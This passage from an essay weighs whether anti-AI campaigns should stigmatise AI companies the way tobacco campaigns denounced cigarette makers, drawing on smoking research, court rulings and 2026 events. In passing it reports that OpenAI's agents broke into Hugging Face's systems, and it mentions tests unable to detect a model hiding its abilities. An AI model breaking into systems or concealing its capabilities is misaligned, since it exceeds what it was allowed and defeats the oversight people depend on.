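Evidence from a real campaign is consistent with this. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. There was no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so other events or people's existing interest in the climate might explain part of the link. People who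 say in a survey that they support an organisation also may not march with it.

The effect depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for about fifty years when Just Stop Oil appeared, and many British people already knew of it. PauseAI and Stop AI are much newer and have similar names and aims. After the firebomb attack on Altman's home, both had to distance themselves from the suspect. Someone who hears only that an "anti-AI activist" attacked a house has no moderate group in mind to compare him with.

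## Whether the campaign against the tobacco industry is a usable model

For decades health campaigners urged smokers to quit. By the 1990s some were also campaigning to make the tobacco industry, and not only smoking, socially unacceptable, a strategy they came to call industry denormalization. It is an attractive precedent for people who want to accuse AI companies, because it relied on anger at a handful of large firms and because researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of teenagers to find out what it achieved, although they mostly measured whether the teenagers smoked.

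### From the smoker to the manufacturer

California ran the first campaign with a strong anti-industry element. Bruce Silverman, who headed the advertising agency behind it in the mid-1990s, called the attack on the industry the "bedrock" on which every other message rested. Garfield Mahood, a Canadian campaigner, quoted Silverman in *Tobacco Industry Denormalization* (2004), a Non-Smokers' Rights Association publication in which Mahood set out the theory behind this approach.

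Mahood chose the word because he thought the companies had spent decades making themselves look normal, and he wanted to reverse that. They had sponsored sports and the arts, financed political parties, put executives on hospital boards and paid for university courses in business ethics.

Mahood insisted that denormalizing the industry was different from denormalizing smoking, which he regarded as the old habit of preaching to individuals. He argued that children don't create epidemics, and he quoted a health official who compared ignoring the tobacco industry to ignoring mosquitoes in a malaria epidemic. He wanted campaigners to write that tobacco industry products, rather than smoking, kill 47,000 Canadians a year. He also suspected the companies of blurring the distinction so that they could accuse campaigners of attacking their customers.

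*Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* cites several studies, mostly qualitative, which suggest that tobacco denormalization has helped to stigmatise people who still smoke, including those who have tried to quit and failed. An AI campaign could make the same mistake by shaming a student for using a chatbot when its complaint is against the company that built it.

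Mahood's argument has four steps:

1. Campaigners expose how the companies deceived the public, preferably with the companies' own documents.
2. People get angry with the companies. Teenagers rebel against an industry instead of their parents, and adult smokers stop blaming themselves for having started.
3. The issue becomes urgent, and legislators stop treating the industry as an ordinary business.
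4. Legislators pass measures such as tobacco taxes and workplace smoking bans, which Mahood thought changed behaviour much more than education did.

Mahood cared most about the last two steps, which AI campaigners who want a law or a treaty also need. Geoffrey Miller's plan to stigmatise the AI industry has a similar structure, though Miller targets individuals and Mahood wrote mostly about companies. Mahood did reprint a British Columbia judge's remark that he would rather have dinner with a man convicted of manslaughter than with someone who sells cigarettes to children.

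### Sixty articles on blaming the industry

Three researchers searched for everything published on the subject up to December 2010. They found 60 articles reporting 56 studies, 46 of them American. The studies measured nine outcomes related to smoking, and the table gives the main ones.

| Outcome | Studies | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people smoke | 13 | Mostly less smoking where campaigns ran or where people distrusted the industry; one school programme had no effect |
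| Whether they start | 5 | Mostly fewer starting among those who had seen more of a campaign |
| Whether they intend to smoke | 17 | Mixed |
| Whether smokers intend to quit | 8 | Mostly more intending to; some studies found no link |
| How many of their peers they think smoke | 2 | Lower estimates |

The reviewers concluded that denormalization works, at least when a campaign reaches a whole population. In one study they reviewed, youth smoking fell almost twice as fast in states with anti-industry campaigns as in other states.

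Most of this evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. About two-thirds of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they surveyed different people at one or more points in time and didn't follow anyone. A survey like that can show that teenagers who distrust cigarette companies smoke less, but it can't show why. Perhaps smokers think better of the companies because they don't want to believe they were fooled. All the studies also relied on what people said about their own smoking. The foundation that ran the largest campaign paid for at least 12 of the studies that evaluated that campaign.

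The randomised experiments were less encouraging. In three of them, adolescents saw various kinds of anti-smoking ads, and those about the industry's manipulation did not reduce intentions to smoke. The reviewers replied that a brief viewing is a poor test of a campaign that people see for years, and that in one trial only 34% of participants correctly identified the anti-industry ads. That defence is reasonable, but if the message works only after long repetition, a few marches a year may do very little.

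In another experiment, Australian adults watched either *The Insider*, a film about the tobacco industry's deceit, or *Erin Brockovich*, which has a similar plot but isn't about tobacco. Those who saw *The Insider* thought tobacco executives were less honest and more powerful. Their intentions to smoke also fell, but that drop disappeared once the researchers included people who answered late. The rise in perceived power could also work against a campaign, because people who think executives are powerful may doubt that anyone can stop them.

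### The "truth" campaign

Florida started a campaign called "truth" in April 1998, and the American Legacy Foundation launched a national version in early 2000. Cigarette companies paid for the national campaign under a 1998 settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states. The settlement required them to provide $250 million for public education in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years, a total of $1.45 billion. The foundation made its advertisements confrontational to reach rebellious teenagers, who were the most likely to start smoking.

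*American Legacy Foundation v. Lorillard Tobacco Company*, a 2005 court ruling published by FindLaw, describes many of the foundation's anti-smoking ads. In "Congress", a young woman outside the Capitol recalls that a tobacco executive testified in 1994 that he didn't believe nicotine was addictive. She then produces a 1963 memo from his company stating that it is, and suggests that maybe he never got the memo. In "SCUM", a man who appears to be homeless explains that executives used that acronym for a plan to market cigarettes to gay and homeless people. In "Body Bags", teenagers pile 1,200 bags outside a tobacco company's offices, one for each person tobacco kills in a day.

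Many of these ads feature victims. In "Choice", a woman called Linda says she is dying of emphysema because of a decision she made at sixteen. In "Unclear", a young man paints a memorial to his father, who died of throat cancer. Because the campaign used culprits and victims together, its success can't show AI campaigners that naming a culprit is enough without victims.

*Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) used surveys of about 50,000 American students each spring from 1997 to 2002 to estimate the success of the "truth" campaign. It compared changes in smoking with the "dose" of advertising students were likely to have received. Smoking fell from 25.3% of students in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the paper attributed about 22% of the fall to the campaign, or roughly 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points.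 That is a large effect for a set of advertisements, but by this estimate nearly four-fifths of the decline had other causes.

According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates social programmes, youth smoking was already falling by 3.2% a year before the national launch. It fell by 6.8% a year afterwards. The dose comparison is better evidence than this faster decline, because a nationwide cause such as a new federal law wouldn't be expected to have its largest effects where the foundation had advertised most. But the doses weren't assigned at random, so places that saw more of the ads may have differed in other ways. The research also wasn't independent of the campaign. Cheryl Healton, who co-wrote it, presented a version of it as the foundation's president and chief executive, according to the listing for *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between youth smoking*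 (Healton, Farrelly and colleagues).

Later accounts are more favorable. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* credits "truth" with keeping more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years.

Philip Morris was running its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", which researchers could compare with "truth". *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds by telephone before "truth" began and again ten months into it. Studies of the two campaigns associated "truth" with stronger anti-tobacco beliefs and the Philip Morris ads with a more favourable view of the industry.

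Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed young people over time and found that those who remembered the "truth" campaign were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the Philip Morris ads were more likely to say they would smoke soon, though there was no clear difference in how many started. Philip Morris had pulled the television ads by September 2002. Myers (2002), in *Philip Morris' Termination of Ineffective 'Anti-Smoking' Ads Is Positive Step*, welcomed the decision but urged tobacco companies to stop opposing prevention programmes that worked.

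This comparison favors "truth", because a cigarette maker has little reason to produce a persuasive advertisement against smoking. The campaigns also differed in sponsor, tone and message, so the difference in results may have come from blaming the industry or from better advertising.

Anti-smoking campaigns had to continue for their effects to last. For *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (2010), Dietz, Westphal and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 young Floridians at a time, during the state's campaign and after it ended. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over. In *Examining the effectiveness of public education campaigns* (2019), Bayly, Cotter and Carroll repeat a saying in the field that anti-smoking advertising acts "like a spring, rather than a screw", because smoking rises again when the advertising stops.

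Later reviews, summarised by Bayly and colleagues, support the anti-industry message but don't rank it first. The US Surgeon General's 2012 report found that messages about the industry's deceptive practices and messages about damage to health were both particularly effective with young people. A review of research from 2008 to 2013 found ten studies that compared messages directly, and health messages did better in six of them. A 2017 Cochrane review with stricter standards for evidence found that only three of eight youth campaigns had significantly reduced smoking. For adults, the best ads were emotional ones about disease, often with graphic pictures or a sufferer's own story. The main alternative to blaming the industry was therefore to show what its product had done to people, which a campaign about extinction can't do because there are no victims yet.

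### The clause against vilification

The settlement that paid for the "truth" campaign barred the foundation from any lobbying and limited how it could spend the education money. It could spend that money only on material about the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco, and not on any "personal attack on, or vilification of," a person or company, "whether individually or collectively".

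In July 2001 the tobacco company Lorillard threatened to sue over a radio ad called "Dog Walker", in which a man phones Lorillard and offers to sell it dog urine because urine, like cigarettes, contains urea. The foundation behind the ad went to court first, in February 2002, and asked a Delaware judge to declare that its ads complied with the settlement. Losing could have shut the foundation down, according to Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal*.

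Lorillard thought vilification covered anything that tended to "degrade, disparage, or lessen the standing of another", which would have ruled out almost any advertisement about the industry's past. The foundation thought that vilification had to be both extremely intense and untrue. The Court of Chancery sided with the foundation in 2005, partly because a reference to "Big Tobacco" didn't identify anyone specifically enough to be a personal attack.

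The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result in 2006 but rejected that reason. The clause covered companies "collectively", so the foundation could not avoid it by leaving out their names. The court instead used dictionaries to define vilification as a denunciation that is "both unfounded and abusive or slanderous", and a personal attack as a verbal assault made in an invidious, belligerent, offensive or fiercely critical manner.

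The ads passed on both counts. Lorillard had conceded that the court could assume the ads were true, and the judges repeatedly mentioned how friendly the young people in them were. In "Shredder", the young people offer a tobacco company a giant shredder for its embarrassing reports. In "Lie Detector", they try to deliver a lie detector to a marketing executive and leave when the guards ask them to.

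Visitors to the foundation's website could fill in the blanks of a ready-made email and send it to tobacco company employees. The email included a question about how the executive could "____ with [himself]" and ended with the hope that the Lord would have mercy on his "pathetic ____". Many of the messages were malevolent, and some contained profanity despite a warning on the site. The Court of Chancery held that the emails were personal attacks but ordered no remedy, because Lorillard had spent less than $1,000 to block them and the foundation had removed the feature. The Supreme Court left that decision in place.

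The judges therefore allowed the foundation to publicise what the companies had done and mock them for it, but not to help strangers abuse their staff. They were interpreting a contract that no AI campaigner has signed, so their ruling doesn't settle what an AI campaign may lawfully say. It's still a useful test of how a campaign treats its targets. Irreplaceable's page of quotations from the AI industry resembles "Congress" and would probably pass. The expletives that marchers chanted against Sam Altman and Dario Amodei probably wouldn't, and neither would Miller's advice to call AI researchers evil.

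But a friendly tone isn't always enough to keep an ad from frightening people. In the ad "Hypnosis", three young people drive around a rich suburb at night looking for tobacco executives' homes, while a soothing voice from their loudspeaker tells the residents to look for new jobs. The judges accepted that the young people were trying to be helpful. After the firebomb attack on Altman's home, an AI group that copied this ad would frighten people even if it spoke kindly.

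### Tobacco and AI compared

Several writers have compared AI companies with cigarette makers, mainly because of both industries' influence on research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that a large majority of the computer scientists it examined had taken money from big technology companies or worked for one. Abdalla and Abdalla ask readers to imagine a conference on the harms of tobacco at which Big Tobacco funded many of the speakers and much of the event. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) makes a similar charge and predicts that executives and lobbyists will use friendly research to oppose regulation. *AI's 'Big Tobacco' Moment Is Coming* (2026) discusses OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a video podcast about business and technology. Mahood would probably have seen the purchase as an industry's attempt to make itself look normal.

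These comparisons are about how the two industries behave, and it doesn't follow that the same campaign would work against both. Miller comes closer to proposing such a campaign, since he wants investors to shun AI as many already shun tobacco.

AI campaigners have no deaths to point to, as tobacco campaigners did. They can reply that "Congress" and "SCUM" are about lying and contempt, and that neither shows a body. But viewers of "Congress" already knew that cigarettes kill, which is why a lie about nicotine seemed so outrageous. Catching an AI company in a lie about a danger that many people doubt would probably cause less anger.

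The science was also settled long before "truth" began. Researchers had linked cigarettes to lung cancer by the 1950s, whereas estimates of the risk from superintelligence are judgments about an event that has never happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues, however, that industries have repeatedly demanded more evidence to put off regulation until long after it was needed. Kayser-Bril traces the tobacco industry's use of this tactic to a meeting of cigarette executives in December 1953. This history is a good reason not to insist on certainty, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, because people also ask for more evidence about dangers that turn out to be imaginary.

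Mahood's first step was to expose deceit, and this is the step that fits AI worst. Cigarette companies denied what their own files showed, until leaks and lawsuits made those files public. A state attorney general who defended the "truth" campaign praised its use of facts "derived directly from the industry's own documents", according to The Newtown Bee. AI companies, by contrast, have published much of the case against themselves. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to Fortune (2026).

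In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport argues that candour doesn't help the companies. If they believe their products could destroy humanity, he says, they must stop at once and do all they can to stop their rivals. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of shareholders. His dilemma is a good substitute for a secret memo because it needs only public statements. But it leaves out an executive who believes that the danger is real and that a careful company reduces it. She may be mistaken, but a campaign in the style of "truth" would have no lie to expose.

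The companies may also be damaging their own reputations. Fortune (2026) draws a lesson for Amodei from airlines, which learned to keep mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might make passengers think of a crash. According to a security expert, the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe". If the same applies to AI, executives who keep mentioning extinction are doing some of the denormalizing themselves. That would help campaigners but leave them with less to reveal.

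A story about a broken promise fits the tobacco model better. "Congress" sets an executive's testimony beside an earlier document from his own company, and anyone could do the same with Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause and the 2026 policy that dropped it. A fair comparison would have to include the reasons Anthropic gave. Lorillard lost partly because it couldn't show that the ads were false, and an AI group that exaggerated a company's pledge wouldn't have that protection.

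The two industries' customers also differ. Mahood thought that anger at the tobacco industry could relieve smokers of guilt, since they could tell themselves that a company had addicted them when they were too young to know better. Someone who uses an AI model to write software may have nothing to regret. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) warns that public hostility may hurt the companies when they go public and have to turn critics into customers. But people can dislike an industry and still use what it makes, and those who rely on AI at work may take an attack on the companies as an attack on themselves.

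Teenagers who believed the anti-smoking campaign "truth" could protect themselves immediately by refusing cigarettes, whether or not any law changed. Cancelling an AI subscription wouldn't protect anyone from a rogue superintelligence, and one cancellation makes almost no difference to a company's plans.

Second-hand smoke is a closer comparison, because a waitress in a smoky restaurant didn't choose the risk and couldn't easily avoid it. Mahood praised a Canadian commercial that told viewers some tobacco companies say second-hand smoke "bothers people" and the health ministry says it kills. The remedy was to ban smoking at work, and campaigners against AI likewise want a rule that protects people who never agreed to the danger. But even that commercial featured a victim, Heather Crowe, a waitress who had developed lung cancer without ever smoking.

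There is little evidence in the research on smoking about whether denormalization would produce such a rule. The "truth" foundation could not lobby, so the most closely studied campaign never tried to change the law. Mahood's evidence for his last two steps is mostly testimony. Jake Epp, who as health minister got Canada's main tobacco law through Parliament, said the task would have been easier if people had understood the strategy at the time. His experience gives that opinion some weight, but he was guessing about a campaign that hadn't happened. Surveys show that smokers who want the industry to take more responsibility for the harm it causes are more likely to support regulating it. That link is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that a campaign can influence legislators.

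AI groups would also have far less money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. Two videos by established video makers whom ControlAI paid drew 1.6 million and 1.8 million views. These are good numbers for a small organisation, but Bayly and colleagues report that anti-smoking advertising needs to reach young people an average of about four times a month before it affects how many of them smoke. "Truth" could afford that because the states had already sued the cigarette companies over the cost of treating people their products had made ill.

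## Whether accusation drives away allies inside the companies

In July 2026, people who worked in Anthropic's building walked in and out past a large black flag with the name Stop the AI Race on it (Los Angeles Times, *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, 2026). Some of them presumably worried about the same dangers as the protesters. A safety researcher among them might decide that the protesters didn't understand her work, defend her colleagues and stop answering campaigners' emails. Or she might recognise her own doubts, raise them with her manager and eventually resign.

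People who don't want to make enemies of the industry predict that stigma will make insiders defensive and cut off the contacts outsiders use to learn about the companies and influence them. Geoffrey Miller predicts that it will make insiders speak up or leave. Each prediction could be right about some employees, so a campaign needs to know which reaction is more common and how much the employees who react each way matter.

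### Why outsiders get a worse hearing

People tolerate criticism of their group better when it comes from one of its members. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues called this the intergroup sensitivity effect. In their early experiments, Australians read critical comments about Australia from someone described as either Australian or foreign. They took the comments surprisingly well from a fellow Australian but became defensive when the critic was foreign.

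Expertise doesn't seem to make people more receptive to an outsider's criticism. Hornsey and Imani, in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, found that Australians were more defensive towards foreign critics than Australian ones, however much experience the foreigners had of Australia. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who now leads protests, may therefore get no better a hearing for his background, unless the staff he addresses still think of him as one of their own.

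Most of this research relied on what people said about their reactions, but *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, by Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, measured behavior. In the study, 118 University of Wyoming students had five minutes to answer a comment complaining that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity, and then to solve as many anagrams as possible. The comment was attributed to either a fellow student or a student at a rival university in Colorado. Students who thought it came from the rival spent longer answering it and solved an average of 3.7 anagrams, compared with 5.2 for the others. Both groups agreed with the comment about equally, but 21% personally attacked the outside commenter, while only 3% attacked the fellow student.

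The effect was weaker in two further experiments, in which participants had more reason to get on with the second task.

| Second task | Participants | Extra time spent answering the outsider | Size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | 118 | 39 seconds | 0.64 |
| A funny cartoon | 153 | 22 seconds | 0.32 |
| Anagrams, with a chance to win $30 | 123 | 9 seconds | 0.14 |

The last difference was small enough to be due to chance. AI employees have far more at stake than $30, but that could work in either direction, because their salaries and shares also give them a reason to defend the company. In two final experiments, the effect disappeared after participants affirmed something else they valued about their group. A campaigner might therefore do better to ask employees first what they are proud of, though nobody has tested this at AI companies.

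*Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) found in five experiments with 787 participants that people will even pay to punish an outside critic. FORRT's replication atlas lists one successful replication of the paper, a large preregistered study from 2021. Thürmer and McCrea ran it themselves, so it isn't independent confirmation. They also acknowledged that many of the classic studies had too few participants. More reassuringly, *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) found the effect among African American, European American and Latinx students, and again among non-students.

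The 2021 experiment also found that when an outsider criticised a group, bystanders reacted even more strongly than the group's own members. If that holds for AI, an accusation could put off people who have never worked at an AI company, perhaps because they think groups should keep out of one another's affairs.

All these experiments compare an outsider's criticism with an insider's. Protesters can't choose to be insiders, so their choice is between accusing the companies, criticising them more gently and saying nothing. The experiments don't show that employees who hear an outsider's accusation do less about safety than employees who hear no criticism.

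### Calling someone dishonest or calling her work poor

Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021) offer campaigners a more useful comparison in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*. They asked people to recall criticism they had received at work. Some of it concerned their morality, such as dishonesty or leaving their share of the work to colleagues, and some their competence, such as slow or careless work. The critic was either from their own group or an outsider, usually from another team or department.

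In the first study, with 196 participants, people thought worse of outside critics and were less likely to act on what they said. On a seven-point scale of how well the criticism had worked, outsiders scored 3.2 and insiders 3.9. Whether the criticism was moral made no clear difference to this score in the first study, but in the second, with 385 participants, moral criticism scored 2.9 and criticism of competence 3.4. People in the second study also thought worse of the motives of critics of their morals.

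This suggests that an AI researcher would respond better to "your tests can't detect a model that hides its abilities" than to "you are doing evil". It is also a problem for campaigns about broken promises, which avoid judging a company's character in general but still accuse it of dishonesty. PauseAI could have told Google that its safety report was too thin for outsiders to check, and used the phrase "breach of trust" only with legislators.

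The same research partly supports Miller. Moral criticism made people feel more guilt and shame, and those who felt more were more likely to say they had changed. But they were recalling everyday complaints from colleagues, who didn't want to abolish their jobs. A protester who wants OpenAI shut down isn't offering its staff a way to improve.

### What stigma did to Philip Morris

Tobacco companies' files show how employees react when much of the public despises their employer. McDaniel and Malone (2015), in *What Is Our Story*, analysed 200 documents from Philip Morris, mostly from 1999 to 2002, when the company faced lawsuits, whistleblowers and falling public approval. In a 1998 survey of its American tobacco business, employees rated statements about the company from 1 to 5, and "There is good morale in the company" averaged 2.3, the lowest score reported.

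But employees didn't agree with the company's critics. They gave it 3.8 for social responsibility and 3.7 for ethics, but only 2.8 for whether people could believe senior management. Stigma seems to have made these employees miserable without convincing them that selling cigarettes was wrong. However, anyone it did convince might have left before the survey.

*MBA Recruiting Talking Points/Q&A* (Suter, 1993) gave Philip Morris recruiters the line that "external adversity, far from demoralizing us", had made the company stronger. But in the same year, outside members of the company's board were surprised to notice morale problems in such a profitable business.

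In 1999 Philip Morris began saying that a "bunker mentality" had kept it silent under attack, and in late 2000 its executives added that it had failed to listen to society. McDaniel and Malone regard this apparent admission that stigma makes people defensive as part of a misleading story. The company had lobbied politicians and disputed the science throughout.

Some employees resisted even a modest change of tone. When the company showed an employee focus group an advertisement admitting that light cigarettes were no safer than others, most disliked it, and one asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?" Other employees went much further than their managers wanted. The company offered $250 and a plaque for ideas to reduce youth smoking, and employees sent in about 200 between 1999 and 2002. The ideas included raising the smoking age to 21 nationwide and fining shops that sold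 to children. One employee suggested that the company stop making cigarettes and close its plants.

Philip Morris gave only three awards, one for suggesting an advertisement in an education newspaper. McDaniel and Malone couldn't establish why it rejected the other suggestions. Some insiders still wanted what the critics wanted after years of public hostility, but they couldn't get it adopted. This is a concern for AI campaigners too, since a sympathetic engineer may have no more say over the next training run than a factory worker had over the smoking age.

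### Who still wants to work there

Miller expects stigma to deprive AI companies of talent. Chapman (2020), in *Want to work for a pariah industry*, argues that this has happened to tobacco and quotes the companies' own reports to investors. In one, Lorillard warned that it might have difficulty hiring qualified executives because of "the health and social issues associated with the tobacco industry". According to *The problem with selling a lethal product*, British American Tobacco told its shareholders in 2015 that the impact of such risks had grown.

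Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in these reports, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that hiring "may" be difficult doesn't show that it was. Better evidence would be the number of applicants, or how much extra the companies had to pay new hires. At least some universities kept welcoming tobacco recruiters. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Western Michigan University named Philip Morris USA its "Employer of the Year" for supporting its job fairs. About 400 letters of protest arrived from the United States and 37 other countries.

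Stigma could also harm a campaign's own cause if it deters cautious recruits more than reckless ones, because the reckless would then make up a larger share of the staff. This matters more for AI than for ordinary cigarettes, because a careful employee could make an AI model safer. Miller wouldn't mind losing the safety researchers, because he thinks their work is public relations.

### The insiders that tobacco's critics needed

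Tobacco's critics attacked the companies while relying on insiders. Jeffrey Wigand headed research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993. In an interview that CBS broadcast in 1996, he alleged that the company knew nicotine was addictive and manipulated its effect. Brown & Williamson denied wrongdoing and sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement.

Other insiders contributed documents. According to *Public enemy no. 1*, an account of tobacco money in AIDS charities, lawsuits by states and whistleblowers led to the release of internal files that badly damaged the companies' reputations. The exposure also hurt employees. SourceWatch's *Employee morale at Philip Morris* reproduces a memo that a public relations firm drafted for the company to send its staff during a trial, complaining that the media were "irresponsibly" promoting its historical documents.

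So a hostile public campaign doesn't prevent whistleblowing. But Wigand's case is weak evidence that stigma causes it, because he had also lost his job and had his own quarrel with the company. His story suggests that campaigners should be ready to offer help, such as legal advice, to an insider who has already decided to speak, whatever they think of his former employer.

### What insiders did in 2026

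The September marchers in San Francisco called on AI employees to quit. Trazzi generally tries to make himself hard to ignore. He told Transformer that people pressure a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

Financial Express reported that the July march included people who worked in AI, and Futurism reported that the March protest included former tech workers and researchers. The reports don't show how many of these people worked for the companies they were protesting against.

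The largest public action by employees was "Pacing the Frontier," a July petition to Washington with well over 1,000 signatures. The signatories publicly supported something close to what many protesters wanted, even after months of protests that called their employers reckless. This counts against the strongest version of the first prediction, that accusation closes insiders' minds to the whole cause.

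The letter is much weaker evidence for Miller. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so employees who signed it weren't defying them. The letter also asked the government to act and didn't require either company to do anything alone. An employee could have signed it while thinking the protesters outside were foolish.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the danger of AI and later joined a protest against the company. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, responded to the resignation by publicly giving his own estimate of the risk of extinction. His response fits Hornsey's research, in which people listened more readily to members of their own group, though Hubinger may have held the same view for years.

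Dario Amodei proposed coordinated limits that month in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose title echoes the employees' letter. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him about slowing down, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less receptive.

Employees' own explanations would be the best evidence of the protests' effect. An alignment researcher at OpenAI told Miller that he doubted stigma would work, but his colleagues may not share his view. Transformer quotes Holly Elmore of PauseAI US as saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Pho similarly describes a gap between how urgent safety advocates think the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. If employees share this distaste, they might agree with a protester's argument and still want nothing to do with the protest.

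### What else happened that summer

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and an employee who had ignored every protest could have signed the letter because of that, especially if she knew more about the incident than the public did. The order of these events therefore doesn't show that the marches led to the letter, the letter to the essay, and the essay to Anthropic's six-week delay in November.

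The intrusion may have both enlarged the protests and prompted insiders to speak. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled after it. If the same news also alarmed people inside the companies, protest and dissent would have risen together even if the protests had not influenced any employees. The companies also had commercial and political reasons to change what they said, such as Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

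Comparing companies doesn't show whether accusation drives away allies. Protesters have spent a lot of time outside Anthropic, which has gone further than most of its rivals in calling for restraint. But its leaders were unusually worried about safety before anyone protested, and protesters may have chosen it because they thought it would listen. People have also protested outside Meta and Musk's xAI, and only Musk joined the call to slow down.

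A researcher could learn more by asking the letter's signatories, anonymously, when they decided AI should slow down and what changed their minds. If many of them named a protest they had walked past, that would be some evidence for Miller's view. It would be just as important to ask employees who didn't sign whether the protests had put them off.

### When an accused executive agrees

Amodei has now adopted part of what his accusers wanted. Campaigners could treat this as proof that pressure works, as an attempt to protect his company's reputation, or as a sign that he is on their side.

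The tobacco industry offers some evidence that pressure can force a concession. In 2000, after decades of denial, Philip Morris acknowledged that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. But by then the states' lawsuits had forced the industry into an expensive settlement, and the federal government was suing it for racketeering. Lawsuits are much stronger pressure than bad press, which was all Elliot Callender could threaten during his hunger strike outside Anthropic. Amodei gave a different reason for delaying the company's next model.

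The best evidence for treating concessions as reputation management also comes from Philip Morris. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) follows a task force of 23 senior employees and consultants whom the company asked in 2000 to work out what a responsible tobacco company would do. Its members considered both apologizing for the company's past and limiting advertising to people who had already chosen to smoke. The apology disappeared from their notes within months, and managers gradually weakened the promise about advertising.

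| Date in 2001 | What Philip Morris's draft principles promised on marketing |
|---|---|
| 11 April | To look for methods of marketing that would limit its visibility |
| 22 April | To market its products to adult smokers responsibly |
| 6 June | The same, without advocating smoking or discouraging quitting |
| November | To market its brands responsibly to adults who choose to smoke |

The company also dropped a promise to contribute to society. In April it meant to provide both social and economic value, but by November it promised only returns to its shareholder, the parent company. A member of the task force had warned that an apology without changes in the business would look insincere.

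Campaigners were equally suspicious of the parent company's decision to rename itself Altria. Myers (2001), in *Philip Morris' Name Change is a Desperate Act by a Company*, called it cynical. Smith and Malone (2003), in *Altria Means Tobacco*, later supported his view with internal documents showing that the company had been planning the change for over a decade. *Trust Us*, by the British anti-smoking group ASH, argued that nobody should praise tobacco companies for admitting what they could no longer plausibly deny. But Myers later welcomed the end of the company's youth advertisements.

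An AI company can also make concessions that a cigarette maker couldn't. Philip Morris could hardly stop selling a deadly product and stay in the tobacco business, which may be why its task force struggled to define the company's purpose. Anthropic can delay a new model and keep selling its old ones. An executive who says he wants to slow down may therefore be sincere, although he has more to lose if the delay lasts for years.

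Some evidence supports treating Amodei as an ally. He asked for coordination among companies and delayed a model without waiting for his rivals. If people in the industry listen more readily to insiders, his essay may also have persuaded employees and executives whom no protester could reach. But only seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and a six-week delay is short.

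A campaign can welcome the delay without deciding what Amodei really wants. It can also ask him to publish the conditions for ending it, and check whether later versions of his proposals become vaguer, as Philip Morris's principles did. If he also supports a law that binds Anthropic, and keeps supporting it when it becomes expensive, that will be better evidence of his intentions than the essay. If campaigners denounce every concession as a trick, other executives will have little reason to make one.

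### A break-even calculation

Suppose a campaign accuses a company's researchers of endangering the world. It gains 600 outside supporters, but 12 insiders who used to help it stop doing so. These numbers are invented. Whether the campaign comes out ahead depends on influence, meaning how much one person changes the chance that the campaign gets what it wants:

Net effect = (supporters gained × influence of each) − (insiders lost × influence of each)

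If each outside supporter has an influence of 1, the campaign breaks even when each insider has an influence of 600 ÷ 12 = 50.

| Influence of one insider | Gain from supporters | Loss from insiders | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 60 | +540 |
| 50 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 500 | 600 | 6,000 | −5,400 |

Doubling the number of supporters raises the break-even point to 100, and doubling the number of insiders lost lowers it to 25. A campaign can count its new supporters and roughly estimate how many insiders it has lost, so it probably won't be wrong about either by a factor of 100. It could easily be that wrong about an insider's influence, so the result depends mainly on that influence.

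How many marchers an ally inside a company is worth also depends on what the campaign wants. A researcher who can get more computing power for safety experiments may be worth thousands of marchers to a campaign that wants those experiments, but only a few to one that wants Congress to pass a law, unless she is willing to testify. Stop AI and a group that works with safety researchers could therefore use the same formula and correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same accusation.

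The calculation assumes that accusation loses more insiders than it wins. If Miller is right that accusation wins more, and those it wins are as influential as those it loses, there is no trade-off. But an insider who resigns, as the September marchers wanted, gives up her say over what the company does, though she may gain more influence outside, as Coxon did.

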